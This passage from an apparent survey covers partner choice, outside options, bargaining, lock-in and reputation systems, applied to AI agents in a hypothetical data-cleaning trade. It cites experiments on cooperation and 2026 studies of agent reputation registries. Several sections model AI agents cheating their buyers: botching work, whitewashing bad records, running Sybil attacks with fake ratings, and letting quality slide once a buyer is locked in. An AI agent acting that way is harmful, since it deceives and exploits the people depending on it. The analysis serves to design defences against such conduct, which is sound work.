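Letting donors choose whom to help removes a dilemma that random assignment creates. If a donor is assigned to a defector, giving rewards defection, but refusing spoils the donor's own record because the record doesn't show the reason. A donor that can choose gives to someone else. More detailed records, which don't penalize a donor for refusing to help a defector, raised giving to 85% under random assignment but made almost no difference when donors could choose.

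The effect survived several less favorable assumptions:

| Change to the model with partner choice | Donors gave |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Groups of 10 | 95% |
| Groups of 4 | 71% |
| Choosiness itself can evolve | 88% |
| A random 10% of agents are unable to give | 81% |

When choosiness could evolve, only about half of the strategies in the population were choosy. Roberts also penalized rejections, so a donor that turned down too many candidates might lose its turn. This lowered both choosiness and giving, but neither collapsed.

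These percentages aren't comparable with those of Graser and colleagues. Roberts's agents give to each other once and have no partnership to leave, and their records are accurate and free to consult. His result is best read as an estimate of what partner choice can achieve when accurate information is freely available.

### How quickly must partners be able to change?

In theoretical work, cooperation usually does better when agents can change partners faster. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) simulated 1,000 agents with about 30 links each. The faster agents adjusted their links compared with how fast they changed strategies, the more easily cooperators eliminated defectors. In the hardest prisoner's dilemma they tried, adjusting links fast enough led to full cooperation.

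Russell and colleagues assume that links instantly strengthen between cooperative agents and weaken around uncooperative ones, while agents gradually imitate neighbors with higher payoffs. When b was more than about three times c, cooperation ended up much higher than in a population where everyone is equally linked to everyone else. When b was less than that, cooperation was hardly any higher. The model can show what fast sorting would do, but because its links follow a fixed rule, it can't show whether agents would choose to sort themselves this way.

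Experiments with people have tested whether the freedom to leave raises cooperation. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) recruited participants online and had them play with several network neighbors at once. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzes the data and describes the design. Groups averaged 20 people. To cooperate, a player gave up 50 points per neighbor, and each neighbor received 100. Players had to treat all their neighbors alike. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

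In two of the conditions, the software selected some pairs of players at random after every round. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could cut the link between them, or create one if none existed. Players tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. When 10% of pairs were selected each round, cooperation declined over time, as it did in fixed networks. When 30% were selected, cooperation stayed stable. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (2016), a later experiment that compares its results with earlier ones, puts that stable level at around 60%.

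Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, tested a much wider range of speeds and found no threshold below which changing partners doesn't help, although the earlier result had seemed to suggest one. Their participants played in groups of 24 for 12 rounds. On each link, two cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1. Everyone could see all players' last five moves and decide whom to approach or drop. Either player could cut a link alone, but both had to agree to a new one.

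Cooperation rose significantly when players could make even one change every three rounds. At that speed or faster, it stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, though each further increase in speed helped less. Near the end, cooperation fell as low as in fixed networks. Players knew which round was the last, and the threat of losing a partner has no effect once there are no more rounds to play.

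Only 108 people took part in the experiment's 94 sessions, so each played about 21 games on average. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the conditions and adjusted their estimates for experience, but their players may still have learned the value of cooperating, unlike first-time players.

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, ran 90 sessions with 1,529 people, each of whom played only once. They used the same payoffs as Rand and colleagues and tested nine levels for the share of pairs offered a change each round, from none to all. Sessions lasted 15 rounds, though the players didn't know this. Cooperation started at about 65% and held up best when 70% of pairs were offered a change each round. It declined at lower levels and at 100%.

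| Experiment | Opportunities to change partners | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | 10% of pairs per round | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues | 30% of pairs per round | Stable, around 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | One change per player every three rounds, or more | 80–100% until near the end |
| Shirado and colleagues | 30% of pairs per round | Declined |
| Shirado and colleagues | 70% of pairs per round | Fairly steady, from about 65% |
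| Shirado and colleagues | All pairs, every round | Declined |

The two experiments that tried a 30% rate got different results. Game length may be part of the reason. Rand and colleagues' games lasted five rounds on average, so many would have ended before a slow decline became visible.

The decline at the highest speed probably comes from the rule for making links. In the experiment by Shirado and colleagues, the player deciding for a pair could create a link without the other's agreement. When every pair came up every round, defectors that had just lost a cooperator could often attach themselves again. Cooperators couldn't cut these links as fast as defectors made them, and some gave up and defected. Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that requiring mutual agreement might have changed the outcome. Wang and colleagues did require it, and cooperation was about the same when players could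 change all 23 possible links every round as when they could change five.

Software agents can change partners faster than any of these participants. The comparison suggests that fast switching needn't undermine cooperation as long as an agent can refuse those who approach it. A service that has to accept every request is in a weaker position, like the cooperators in the experiment by Shirado and colleagues.

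### When do people actually leave?

In the original version of Wang and colleagues' experiment, cooperators rarely dropped defectors promptly, although many models assume that they do. Only 10% of all changes to links were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed to them. Most of the assortment came from cooperators avoiding new links with defectors and from defectors seldom approaching cooperators.

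The payoffs explain much of this. A player who could change one link would gain 4 points per round by adding a cooperator but save only 1 by dropping a defector, so it made sense to tolerate some defectors while there were still cooperators to add. But players kept tolerating defectors after almost everyone was linked to everyone else, when cutting a link no longer meant passing up a new one. As defection spread in the later rounds, cooperators responded by defecting too, and cooperation collapsed.

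Wang and colleagues then raised the loss for cooperating with a defector from 1 point to 5 and made two defectors lose 1 each instead of gaining 1. Dropping a defector was now worth more than adding a cooperator. The share of deletions rose to 22%, and in seven of nine trials more than 90% of players cooperated in at least nine of the twelve rounds. The harsher payoffs could have reduced cooperation instead, because they also made it riskier.

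In the data-cleaning trade, a buyer with a slightly careless seller and many other problems may behave like the players in the original game. The buyer can leave without penalty, but its attention is limited, and the seller loses nothing by being slightly careless.

Being able to move away from a bad neighbor does not always work as well as being able to choose a partner. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) had people play a prisoner's dilemma while moving around a partly empty grid. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating the defectors next to them.

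### Sorting or deterrence?

Cooperation can rise in a network where people change partners, either because potential cheats fear losing partners or because cooperative people find each other and are no longer discouraged by cheats. The first reason matters more for decentralized enforcement, since a buyer wants the threat of leaving to deter sellers that would otherwise cheat.

Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They classified participants beforehand as egoistic or prosocial, then formed networks of one type or an even mix of both. The chance to change partners raised cooperation only among the prosocial participants. If deterrence had been the main cause, egoists should have responded at least as strongly, because they had more cheating to give up.

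Other evidence supports deterrence more. In their reanalysis, Jordan and colleagues conclude that players in the 30% condition were fairly likely to switch from defecting to cooperating whatever their neighbors had done, and suggest that these players wanted to attract new partners. But this evidence is mixed, because over all rounds defectors in this condition were still more likely to switch if more of their neighbors cooperated.

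Melamed, Harrell and Simpson followed their 2017 experiment with *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018), which tested whether changing partners works mainly because it makes reputations matter. In the experiment, 2,675 people played in fixed or changing networks with varying amounts of information about each other's past. Reputations influenced whom people chose but not how much they cooperated. That depended only on whether they could change partners, which fits the simulations of Graser and colleagues, where agents know nothing about strangers. But the experiment also identified realistic conditions in which fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changing ones, so the ability to leave doesn't always raise cooperation.

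Outside the laboratory, cooperative people can end up grouped together without much choice of partners. *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith et al., 2018) followed a population whose members often moved between camps. Cooperative people still tended to live together, but the best predictor of how much a person cooperated was the average cooperation of their current campmates. People seem to have adapted to each new camp. This finding does not fit easily with models in which fixed types sort themselves by choosing partners, such as the example of the 900 reliable agents.

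### Competing to be chosen

A person who wants to be chosen may need to be more generous than the other candidates, not just honest. Researchers call this competitive altruism. *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007) tested it with a game. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (2024), two people each decided how much of $10 to donate, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. In some sessions the pairing was random, and in others the third person chose.

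People gave more when a third person could choose between them than when that person only observed their donations. Observation alone can make people more generous, but people were observed in both cases, so the extra giving must have come from the prospect of being picked over a rival.

*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) did not find the same escalation. Its participants could spend money on helping or punishing as third parties, and they spent no more when others could choose them as partners than when others only watched. The paper plausibly suggests that they may have had less reason to compete because being chosen was worth less than in the 2007 experiment. In that experiment, the chosen person received new money to play with, whereas in the later one, the chosen person received only what the new partner decided to send, which might be nothing.

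*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) reports results closer to the original. In its public goods experiment, where group members contribute to a common fund, people cooperated more when others could select them for later groups.

More cooperation can benefit some participants more than others. In the preregistered experiment reported in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2023), most participants, whatever their own type, wanted a partner of one particular type. Over time, participants of other types who couldn't get such a partner changed their preferences, and the gap in accumulated resources widened.

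## How does the value of the outside option change behaviour?

In the last two sections, an agent that left its partner got whatever the matching pool offered. Now suppose that its outside option is worth a fixed amount w in each round that the old partnership would otherwise have lasted. For the seller in the data-cleaning trade, w might be the income from a less profitable customer.

Suppose also that the buyer leaves for good after one botched file. By botching it, the seller saves c once. Afterwards it gets w per round instead of b − c. The partnership would have lasted another δ/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so careful work is at least as good as cheating when

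δ/(1 − δ) × (b − c − w) ≥ c,

which simplifies to δ ≥ c/(b − w).

If w = 0, this is the old threshold of c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.50 at w = 1 and to 0.67 at w = 1.5. At w = 2 the seller does as well alone as in the partnership, so it loses nothing if the buyer leaves, and cooperation becomes impossible.

At δ = 0.8, cooperation can survive if w is at most 1.75. The gifts and small first exchanges described earlier work by lowering w to this level. A cheat that must give up 1.25 before starting again with a cooperative partner gets the equivalent of 1.75 per round.

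### When is the threat to leave credible?

The formula assumes that the buyer will leave, which makes a good outside option look purely harmful. After a botched file, the buyer has to compare w with what it can still expect from this seller. If it expects both of them to defect from then on, staying is worth 0, so any w above 0 is a reason to leave. If the seller promises to do better, the buyer may be tempted to stay.

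Suppose the buyer can give the seller one more chance by cooperating for another round and leaving if the next file is also bad. At δ = 0.8, this is at least as good for the buyer as leaving now if the probability that the seller has reformed is at least (1 + w)/(11 − 4w).

| w | δ needed to deter the seller, if this is the seller's w | Chance of reform needed to keep the buyer, if this is the buyer's w |
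|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | Impossible | 100% |

A buyer with no alternative will stay with almost any seller even after poor work, so a seller that knows this risks little by being careless. A buyer is most likely to get careful work when its own alternative is good and the seller's is poor.

If w is below 0, leaving is worse than mutual defection. This could happen if the buyer's company can't send invoices without a customer list, even a messy one. The buyer then does better to stay and defect in return, which leaves the seller with a payoff of 0. The threshold therefore stays at one third no matter how far w falls.

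In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb also use an evolutionary model to conclude that cooperation has better prospects when the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. In the evolutionary model in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020), even a tiny payoff for exiting eliminates defectors, because defectors paired with each other earn nothing. But this payoff also makes it stable for everyone to exit, presumably because a lone cooperator would have nobody to cooperate with.

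### Unequal options and captive partners

The buyer can cheat too, by describing its files carelessly, so the condition has to hold for each partner with its own w. If the buyer's w is 1.5 and the seller's is 0, δ = 0.5 is high enough to keep the seller honest but too low for the buyer, which needs 0.67.

Switching costs are a common reason why options differ. A one-off cost K lowers w by (1 − δ)K, which spreads the cost over the rounds the partnership is expected to last. Suppose the seller keeps the buyer's records in its own file format, and converting them would cost the buyer 5. An equally good new seller would provide 2 per round, but at δ = 0.8 the conversion cost reduces the buyer's w to 1. The present seller can then let its work deteriorate until the buyer gets barely more than 1 per round without losing the buyer.

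With a conversion cost of 17.5, the buyer's w is −1.5 and the buyer is captive. The seller can now botch every file while the buyer keeps preparing its files carefully and loses 1 per round. If the buyer stopped preparing them carefully, a seller with other customers would leave, and the buyer would have to pay for the conversion. Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, note that fixed unequal options can allow "abusive" outcomes of this kind. They didn't test that case, but their experiment varied the value of leaving in ten other ways.

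### An experiment on the value of leaving

Wilson and Wu recruited 291 people at the University of Pittsburgh to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma framed as a joint project. In each round, each partner chose whether to make an effort, which cost $1. They shared $5 if the project succeeded and $2 if it failed. It succeeded 98% of the time if both made the effort, 50% if only one did and 10% if neither did. Partners saw the result but not each other's choice. On average, mutual cooperation paid each of them $1.47 per round and mutual defection $1.15. After each round there was an 80% chance that another would count for payment.

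In the main treatments, either partner could end the partnership, and both then received the same fixed amount per round. The results below cover all games. The no-exit, $0.75 and $1.25 treatments had three sessions each and the others had one, so the high figure for $0.95 comes from only 16 people.

| Payoff per round after leaving | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated while still together | Rounds 2–5 still together |
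|---|---|---|---|
| No exit possible | 48.5% | 41.7% | 100% |
| $0.75 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 97.0% |
| $0.85 | 63.0% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
| $0.95 | 82.8% | 74.3% | 94.1% |
| $1.05 | 63.2% | 58.4% | 74.9% |
| $1.15 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| $1.25 | 60.2% | 58.6% | 75.8% |
| $1.35 | 53.3% | 51.5% | 74.1% |

Having an exit raised cooperation, even when it paid so little that hardly anyone used it. Wilson and Wu suggest that the option to leave may have helped people think ahead. The size of the exit payoff had no significant effect on cooperation between partners who were still together.

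The value of the outside option did affect how people punished. In their last ten games, players who had cooperated and seen the project fail left 4.4% of the time when leaving paid less than $1, and 27.2% of the time when it paid more. More partnerships therefore ended when leaving paid more, and by round five only about 37% of players were cooperating, compared with roughly half or more when leaving paid less than $1.

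People began leaving in large numbers when leaving paid $1.05, although in theory nobody should leave for less than the $1.15 that mutual defection pays on average. Wilson and Wu attribute this to risk aversion, since a player who defects is certain of only $1 in a given round. Because of these departures, partners achieved only about 24% of the possible gain from cooperation at $1.05, compared with about 47% when leaving paid less than $1. Above $1.05, the figure rose by about ten percentage points for every extra ten cents, mostly because leaving itself became less wasteful.

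The $1.35 treatment comes closest to the case where the formula rules out cooperation. If players could see each other's choices, the formula would put the threshold at 0.70, below the experiment's 0.8. But a project with one defector still succeeded half the time, so much of the cheating went unnoticed, and in theory at least one partner should have left in the first round. More than half of the players cooperated in that round anyway, so the formula is evidently a poor guide to what people will try.

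Three more treatments gave the partners different amounts after a break-up. These results are from the last ten games:

| Who got more after a break-up | Amounts | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperation over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.25 each | 57.1% | 42.1% |
| The one who left | $1.25 and $0.75 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The one left behind | $1.35 and $1.25 | 47.9% | 36.8% |
| The one who had cooperated more | $1.25 and $0.75 | 89.3% | 82.6% |

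When the leaver got more, players chose to leave 88.9% of the time in the first round. If both left at once, they averaged $1.00, less than they would have earned by defecting on each other for the whole game, but players did not want to be left behind. When the partner left behind got more, players tended to stay and defect. When they had made an effort and still failed, they defected 49.2% of the time and left 9.2%.

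The last treatment was the most successful. It gave the victim a good outside option and the cheat a poor one, the combination that the two effects of w suggest. But the computer that divided the money could see the hidden choices, so enforcement was central and perfectly informed. Without such a computer, agents could produce the same pattern only if other partners rejected cheats and accepted their victims, and those partners would need to know who had cheated.

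### Do people treat partners better if those partners can leave?

Wilson and Wu told everyone exactly what leaving was worth, but outside the laboratory people have to guess how easily a partner could replace them. Arai and colleagues had 519 Americans and 520 Japanese play a trust game. One player could send up to 100 points to another, who received triple the amount sent and decided what share to return. The sender could then pay to take points away from the recipient. The partners were in fact computer programs.

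Participants also rated how easily people around them can form new relationships. Those who thought it was easier for others returned more points in the first round and spent less on punishment. Participants' ratings of their own chances of finding new partners didn't help predict either behavior, although by the formula, better chances should have made them less careful.

Telling people outright that partners could switch after two rounds had a weaker effect. It did not change how much they punished or how much they returned on average. Among Americans, though, ratings were linked to the amount returned only when switching was possible, while in Japan they were linked either way.

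These links are correlations, and participants filled in the ratings after the game, when how they had been treated could have affected their answers. The comparison between countries also contradicts the pattern. People in Japan generally see fewer opportunities to change partners than Americans do, yet the Japanese participants returned more points and punished less. By the second round the ratings hardly mattered, because people were responding to how their partner had behaved.

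The results on leaving were clearer. About 38% of those who had the choice wanted a new partner. Being cheated more than quadrupled the odds of wanting to leave, and being punished tripled them. Punishment raised the odds almost tenfold among people who had returned 40% of the points, which left both players with nearly equal totals, so harsh treatment can drive off good partners.

### The outside option in bargaining

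Outside options matter differently when partners bargain over the price of the cleaning. Mutual cooperation in the data-cleaning trade creates a joint gain of 4 per round. In theory, two equally patient partners who make alternating offers in quick succession will each get about 2.

A seller offered 2 might threaten to leave for an outside option worth 1 unless it gets more. The buyer can ignore this, because the seller would be giving up 2 to get 1. If the outside option is worth 2.5, the buyer has to match it but doesn't need to offer more. Economists call this the outside option principle. It grew out of work in the 1980s, including *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986).

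An older method gives each side the value of its outside option and then splits what remains. It predicts that the seller will get 2.5 if the seller's outside option is worth 1, and 3.25 if it is worth 2.5. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory, and the newer principle performed well against the older method.

Even when the seller's outside option, w, is too low to change the price, it can still make cheating more tempting. At w = 1 the seller still gets 2, but the δ needed to keep it honest rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If w is 2.5 and the buyer only matches that, the seller loses nothing when the buyer leaves, so the threat of leaving no longer deters cheating.

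The principle is less reliable when the outside option is another negotiation. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller with one item and two possible buyers. If the buyers value it at 10 and 8, the principle predicts a price of 8. Abreu and Manea show that any price from 5 to 10 is possible in equilibrium when the players are very patient. Prices can be low if everyone expects the seller to keep returning to whichever buyer has just refused, because the buyers then hardly compete.

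The effect of an outside option also depends on when an agent can take it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe a model by Avner Shaked of "high tech" markets in which traders make binding deals quickly by telephone. A trader can leave as soon as the other side refuses an offer, and so can present any offer as final. The other side believes this in only some equilibria. Software agents that negotiate in milliseconds may be closer to Shaked's traders than to two people haggling face to face.

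### Paying more than the alternative

If a seller has no reason to be honest when the buyer only matches its outside option, the buyer has to pay more. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) makes this argument about jobs. In its model, employers catch shirkers only some of the time and can do nothing worse than fire them. A worker who could immediately get an identical job would lose nothing by being fired, so the job has to pay more than the alternative. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage.

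By the same reasoning, if the buyer in the data-cleaning trade notices a botched file only with probability q, the seller stays honest only if the partnership is worth at least c(1 − δ)/(qδ) more per round than w. With c = 1 and δ = 0.8, this premium is 0.25 if the buyer catches every botched file, 1.25 if it catches one in five, and 2.50 if it catches one in ten. A buyer that catches fewer botched files therefore has to pay more to keep the seller honest. Shapiro and Stiglitz likewise expect firms that find monitoring expensive to pay higher wages for identical workers.

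One employer can pay more than the others, but if they all raise wages, a worker's outside option improves too and the premium disappears. But higher wages also lead firms to hire fewer people, so a fired worker faces a period of unemployment. In the model's equilibrium, unemployment is just high enough to keep workers from shirking.

The wage has to exceed unemployment benefit plus the cost of effort by at least

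(cost of effort / detection rate) × (rate at which jobs end / unemployment rate + interest rate).

Suppose effort costs 1 per month, shirking is detected at a monthly rate of 0.2, jobs end at a monthly rate of 0.02, and interest is 1% per month. The premium is then 1.05 at 10% unemployment, 2.05 at 5% and 5.05 at 2%, and it grows without limit as unemployment approaches zero. Unemployment benefits raise wages for the same reason a higher w raises the threshold. Frequent job changes also weaken discipline, because they create vacancies that shorten the wait for a new job. Shapiro and Stiglitz find that a small tax on turnover would be desirable.

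### Cheap search and lock-in among AI agents

AI agents that can find a replacement partner in seconds have a high outside option, w. If all partners are equally good and cooperate immediately, w is close to b − c, the level at which cooperation breaks down. Kranton (1996) reached a similar conclusion in *Reciprocal Exchange* about people who trade favors instead of using a market. Reciprocity is easier to enforce when the market is harder to search, and a large market can destroy reciprocity even where reciprocity is more efficient.

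Easier search does not necessarily raise w for a seller that can copy itself, because losing one buyer frees no capacity for another. It does raise w for a buyer that has only one batch of records to hand out each week. This combination is good for the quality of the cleaning but makes it harder to hold the buyer to its side of the bargain.

Lock-in can reverse these positions. After a year with one provider, a buyer may have its records in that provider's format and its instructions tuned to that provider's model. The buyer can still find another seller in seconds, but moving may take weeks. If the provider has many customers, only the buyer's w has fallen. A provider that can estimate the cost of moving can also calculate how much worse its work can get before the buyer leaves, as in the example with a conversion cost of 5.

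The buyer can protect itself by keeping its records in an open format, or by regularly sending a few batches to a second seller. Both cost something, but in that example the seller could take up to 1 per round from a locked-in buyer, so it is worth spending anything less than 1 per round to stay free to move. The seller will be more careful only if it knows that the buyer can move.

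## What must agents know about one another, and how can records be faked?

A cheat's outside option depends largely on what its next partner knows. A seller that botches a file can start afresh with another buyer, but that buyer may refuse to deal if it has heard about the botched file. Information about past conduct can therefore replace the entry costs described earlier, with the advantage that it burdens only agents with bad records. But the records must be true, and cheats must be unable to escape them.

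### From private experience to a public record

Suppose a seller in the data-cleaning trade works for a different buyer each round and has an 80% chance of staying in business for another round. Honest work earns it 2 per round. Cheating adds 1 on an ordinary file and could add more on a more valuable job. The table shows the largest one-time gain from cheating that the fear of losing later business can outweigh.

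| What later buyers know | How they respond | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own experience | They treat the seller as honest | 0 |
| The seller's last move | The next buyer defects for one round | 2.4 |
| Gossip that reaches half of them | Those who hear it refuse to deal | 4 |
| A full public record | All of them refuse to deal | 8 |

In the second row, the seller can clear its record only by working carefully for a buyer that defects. It then gets −1 instead of 2, and it has an 80% chance of still being in business to bear this loss. In the last row, it loses 2 in each of the four further rounds it can expect.

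Knowing a stranger's last move is therefore enough to deter ordinary cheating, even if the same two agents never meet twice. The condition is again δ ≥ c/b, but δ is now the chance that the seller stays in business, which is usually higher than the chance that one partnership lasts. This information leaves out the reason for the move, so a buyer that has just punished a cheat looks like a cheat itself, as did the donors in Roberts's simulations who refused to help defectors.

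Gossip can include the reason, and in this example it deters ordinary cheating even if it reaches only one later buyer in eight. But rival sellers may gain a lot by inventing false warnings, while buyers gain little by passing on true ones. With a full public record, a buyer can check whom the seller defected against and what that agent had done before.

### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

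Only the method in the first row of the table works without stable names. An agent that can freely get new names can escape a bad record, which is known as whitewashing. It can also use many names at once to praise itself or slander its rivals, which is known as a Sybil attack.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate how much whitewashing harms honest agents in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, everyone can see the full history of every name, but any player can change its name for free. Players meet at random each round in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. After each round, a share α of them leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

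If names were permanent, players could trust newcomers and punish a cheater for one round. When players can freely change names, a cheater avoids the punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could still deter cheating if they all defected as soon as anyone cheated, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake or causes trouble on purpose in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

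The alternative is for newcomers to cooperate with veterans even though veterans sometimes defect against them. In a population of 1,000 players with 10% replaced each round, about 90 of the 100 newcomers meet a veteran. If veterans defect in 58% of these meetings, a round as a newcomer is worth 1.11 less than a round as a veteran. A cheat has a 90% chance of remaining in the game to take that loss, so its expected loss is 1, the same amount it gained by cheating.

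Each time a veteran collects dues, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. This happens about 53 times per round, so the population earns 947 instead of 1,000, a loss of 5.3%. If a share α of players is replaced each round, the loss is α/(2 − α), which is 0.5% at 1% turnover and 11% at 20%. With the payoffs of the data-cleaning trade, the loss at 10% turnover would be 3.6%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes are rare but do occur, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which members distrust newcomers. Some distrust is therefore unavoidable when participants can easily change names. It could do serious harm among AI agents if their operators start and retire them quickly.

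Newcomers' dues are often milder than outright defection. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. People trading cards online expected newcomers to send their cards first.

An entry fee avoids the waste but affects rich and poor players differently. Suppose α is 10% and rich players care a hundred times less about money than poor ones. The fee has to be about 111 to deter the rich players, but a poor player can expect to gain only 10 over a lifetime in the game. Similarly, a fee high enough to discipline a large company's agents could keep out a hobbyist's.

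### When does an agent cash in its record?

Dues give an agent a reason to protect its good reputation, but a good reputation also lets it steal more. *Tempting the Agent* models both effects. An agent's record consists of its average score and its maturity, the amount of evidence behind that score, and both attract business. In each round, the agent can work honestly for a fee or take a share of the money clients have entrusted to it and start again with a poor record.

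In the paper's baseline, the fee is 6% of the business handled and a cheat can take 70%. In a market where reputations change very slowly, an agent that handles $1,000 per round can earn $60 per round by working honestly or take $700 now by cheating. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the honest income is worth $600 in total, which is less than the agent could steal. If each round counts for 95%, the honest income is worth $1,200, which is more than it could steal.

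Starting again also has a cost, which in this model is the same for large and small agents. In the 90% case, the paper's formula implies that agents cheat if they handle more than about 45% of the most business any agent can attract, and otherwise stay honest. A buyer that simply picks the agent with the best record would then pick one of those most tempted to cheat.

Collateral can change this. Suppose the agent has to deposit $200 that it loses if it cheats, and locking up the money costs it $6 per round. Cheating now brings only $500, while honest work brings $54 per round, worth $540 in total. The deposit deters cheating even if the agent can return under a new name, because it would still lose the money.

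A deposit also makes additional business less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to work on improving its score. The paper therefore recommends the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

In this model, a cheat does better if it can carry on under its old name than if it whitewashes, because it keeps the maturity of its record even if its score falls. Cheating is generally optimal in fewer situations when the market forces a cheat to start again with no record.

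### How a scoring system combines ratings

*Tempting the Agent* assumes that ratings reflect the quality of the work. In practice, a scoring system has to combine ratings from agents that may be mistaken or lying. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards.

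Cairn keeps a good count and a bad count for each agent, both starting at 1. Ratings range from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the good count and 0.2 to the bad count. A rating counts half as much if the rater inspected the service without using it. The amount by which each count exceeds 1 halves every three days.

The good count divided by the sum of the two gives the average. Cairn also calculates a confidence of n/(n + 3), where n is the amount by which the two counts together exceed their starting values. The published score moves from 0.5 toward the average as confidence rises. For a seller of clean data, this might look as follows:

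| Event | Good | Bad | Average | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seller | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ten perfect ratings in a day | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| One botched file that day | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Ten days without ratings | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

No single rating can ruin a seller's reputation, and if a seller stops working, its record fades until it is treated like a newcomer again. By default, Cairn stops recommending a seller when confidence in it is below 0.3. Bad records fade as quickly as good ones, so a seller can whitewash its record by waiting, without changing its name. For example, a seller with ten ratings of zero has a score of 0.18, but after ten idle days its score is back to 0.46.

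Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent. Some always gave wrong answers, some also rated everyone else 0, and some formed cliques whose members praised each other and slandered outsiders. Others answered correctly for a while and then stopped. The system caught 95% of this last group before the simulation ended.

Slanderers and cliques did little damage while they were in the minority. As slanderers approached half of the population, the system went from almost never condemning honest agents to condemning nearly all of them. Any scheme that simply pools ratings is therefore vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many names to become the majority. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) offers a partial remedy by combining a similar score with EigenTrust, an algorithm that accounts for how trustworthy the raters are.

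Choosing partners strictly by score also made the system worse at identifying liars. When agents picked partners at random, it identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. When agents refused to deal with anyone below a minimum score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody used the suspect agents enough to produce evidence against them.

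Warnings were also hard to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records by task, the right entry appeared in the first five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. If a buyer searches for data cleaners and sees no complaints about one of them, that is only weak evidence that the cleaner is reliable.

### Fake ratings for less than a cent

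ERC-8004 is a public registry on several blockchains where agents can obtain an identity and anyone can leave feedback as a client. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to mid-May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
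| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating after removing Sybils | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. Shared funding alone doesn't prove that one actor wrote the reviews, but the largest groups also reviewed one agent after another with the same scores and labels.

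The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of values with almost no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Even if ratings were limited to 100, the median agent could reach an average of 90 with one more perfect rating.

Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback, depending on the blockchain, came without proof of payment or a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence and giving more influence to reviewers who have paid more. These changes would make fake ratings more expensive, but an operator could still buy from its own agent and lose only the transaction fees.

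### Penalties based on complaints

A platform that runs a market can do more than publish ratings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for platforms that see customers' complaints but cannot check whether a seller's claims are true. Some complaints are mistakes, so the design ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. Above that, the seller's rating falls in proportion to

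(1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

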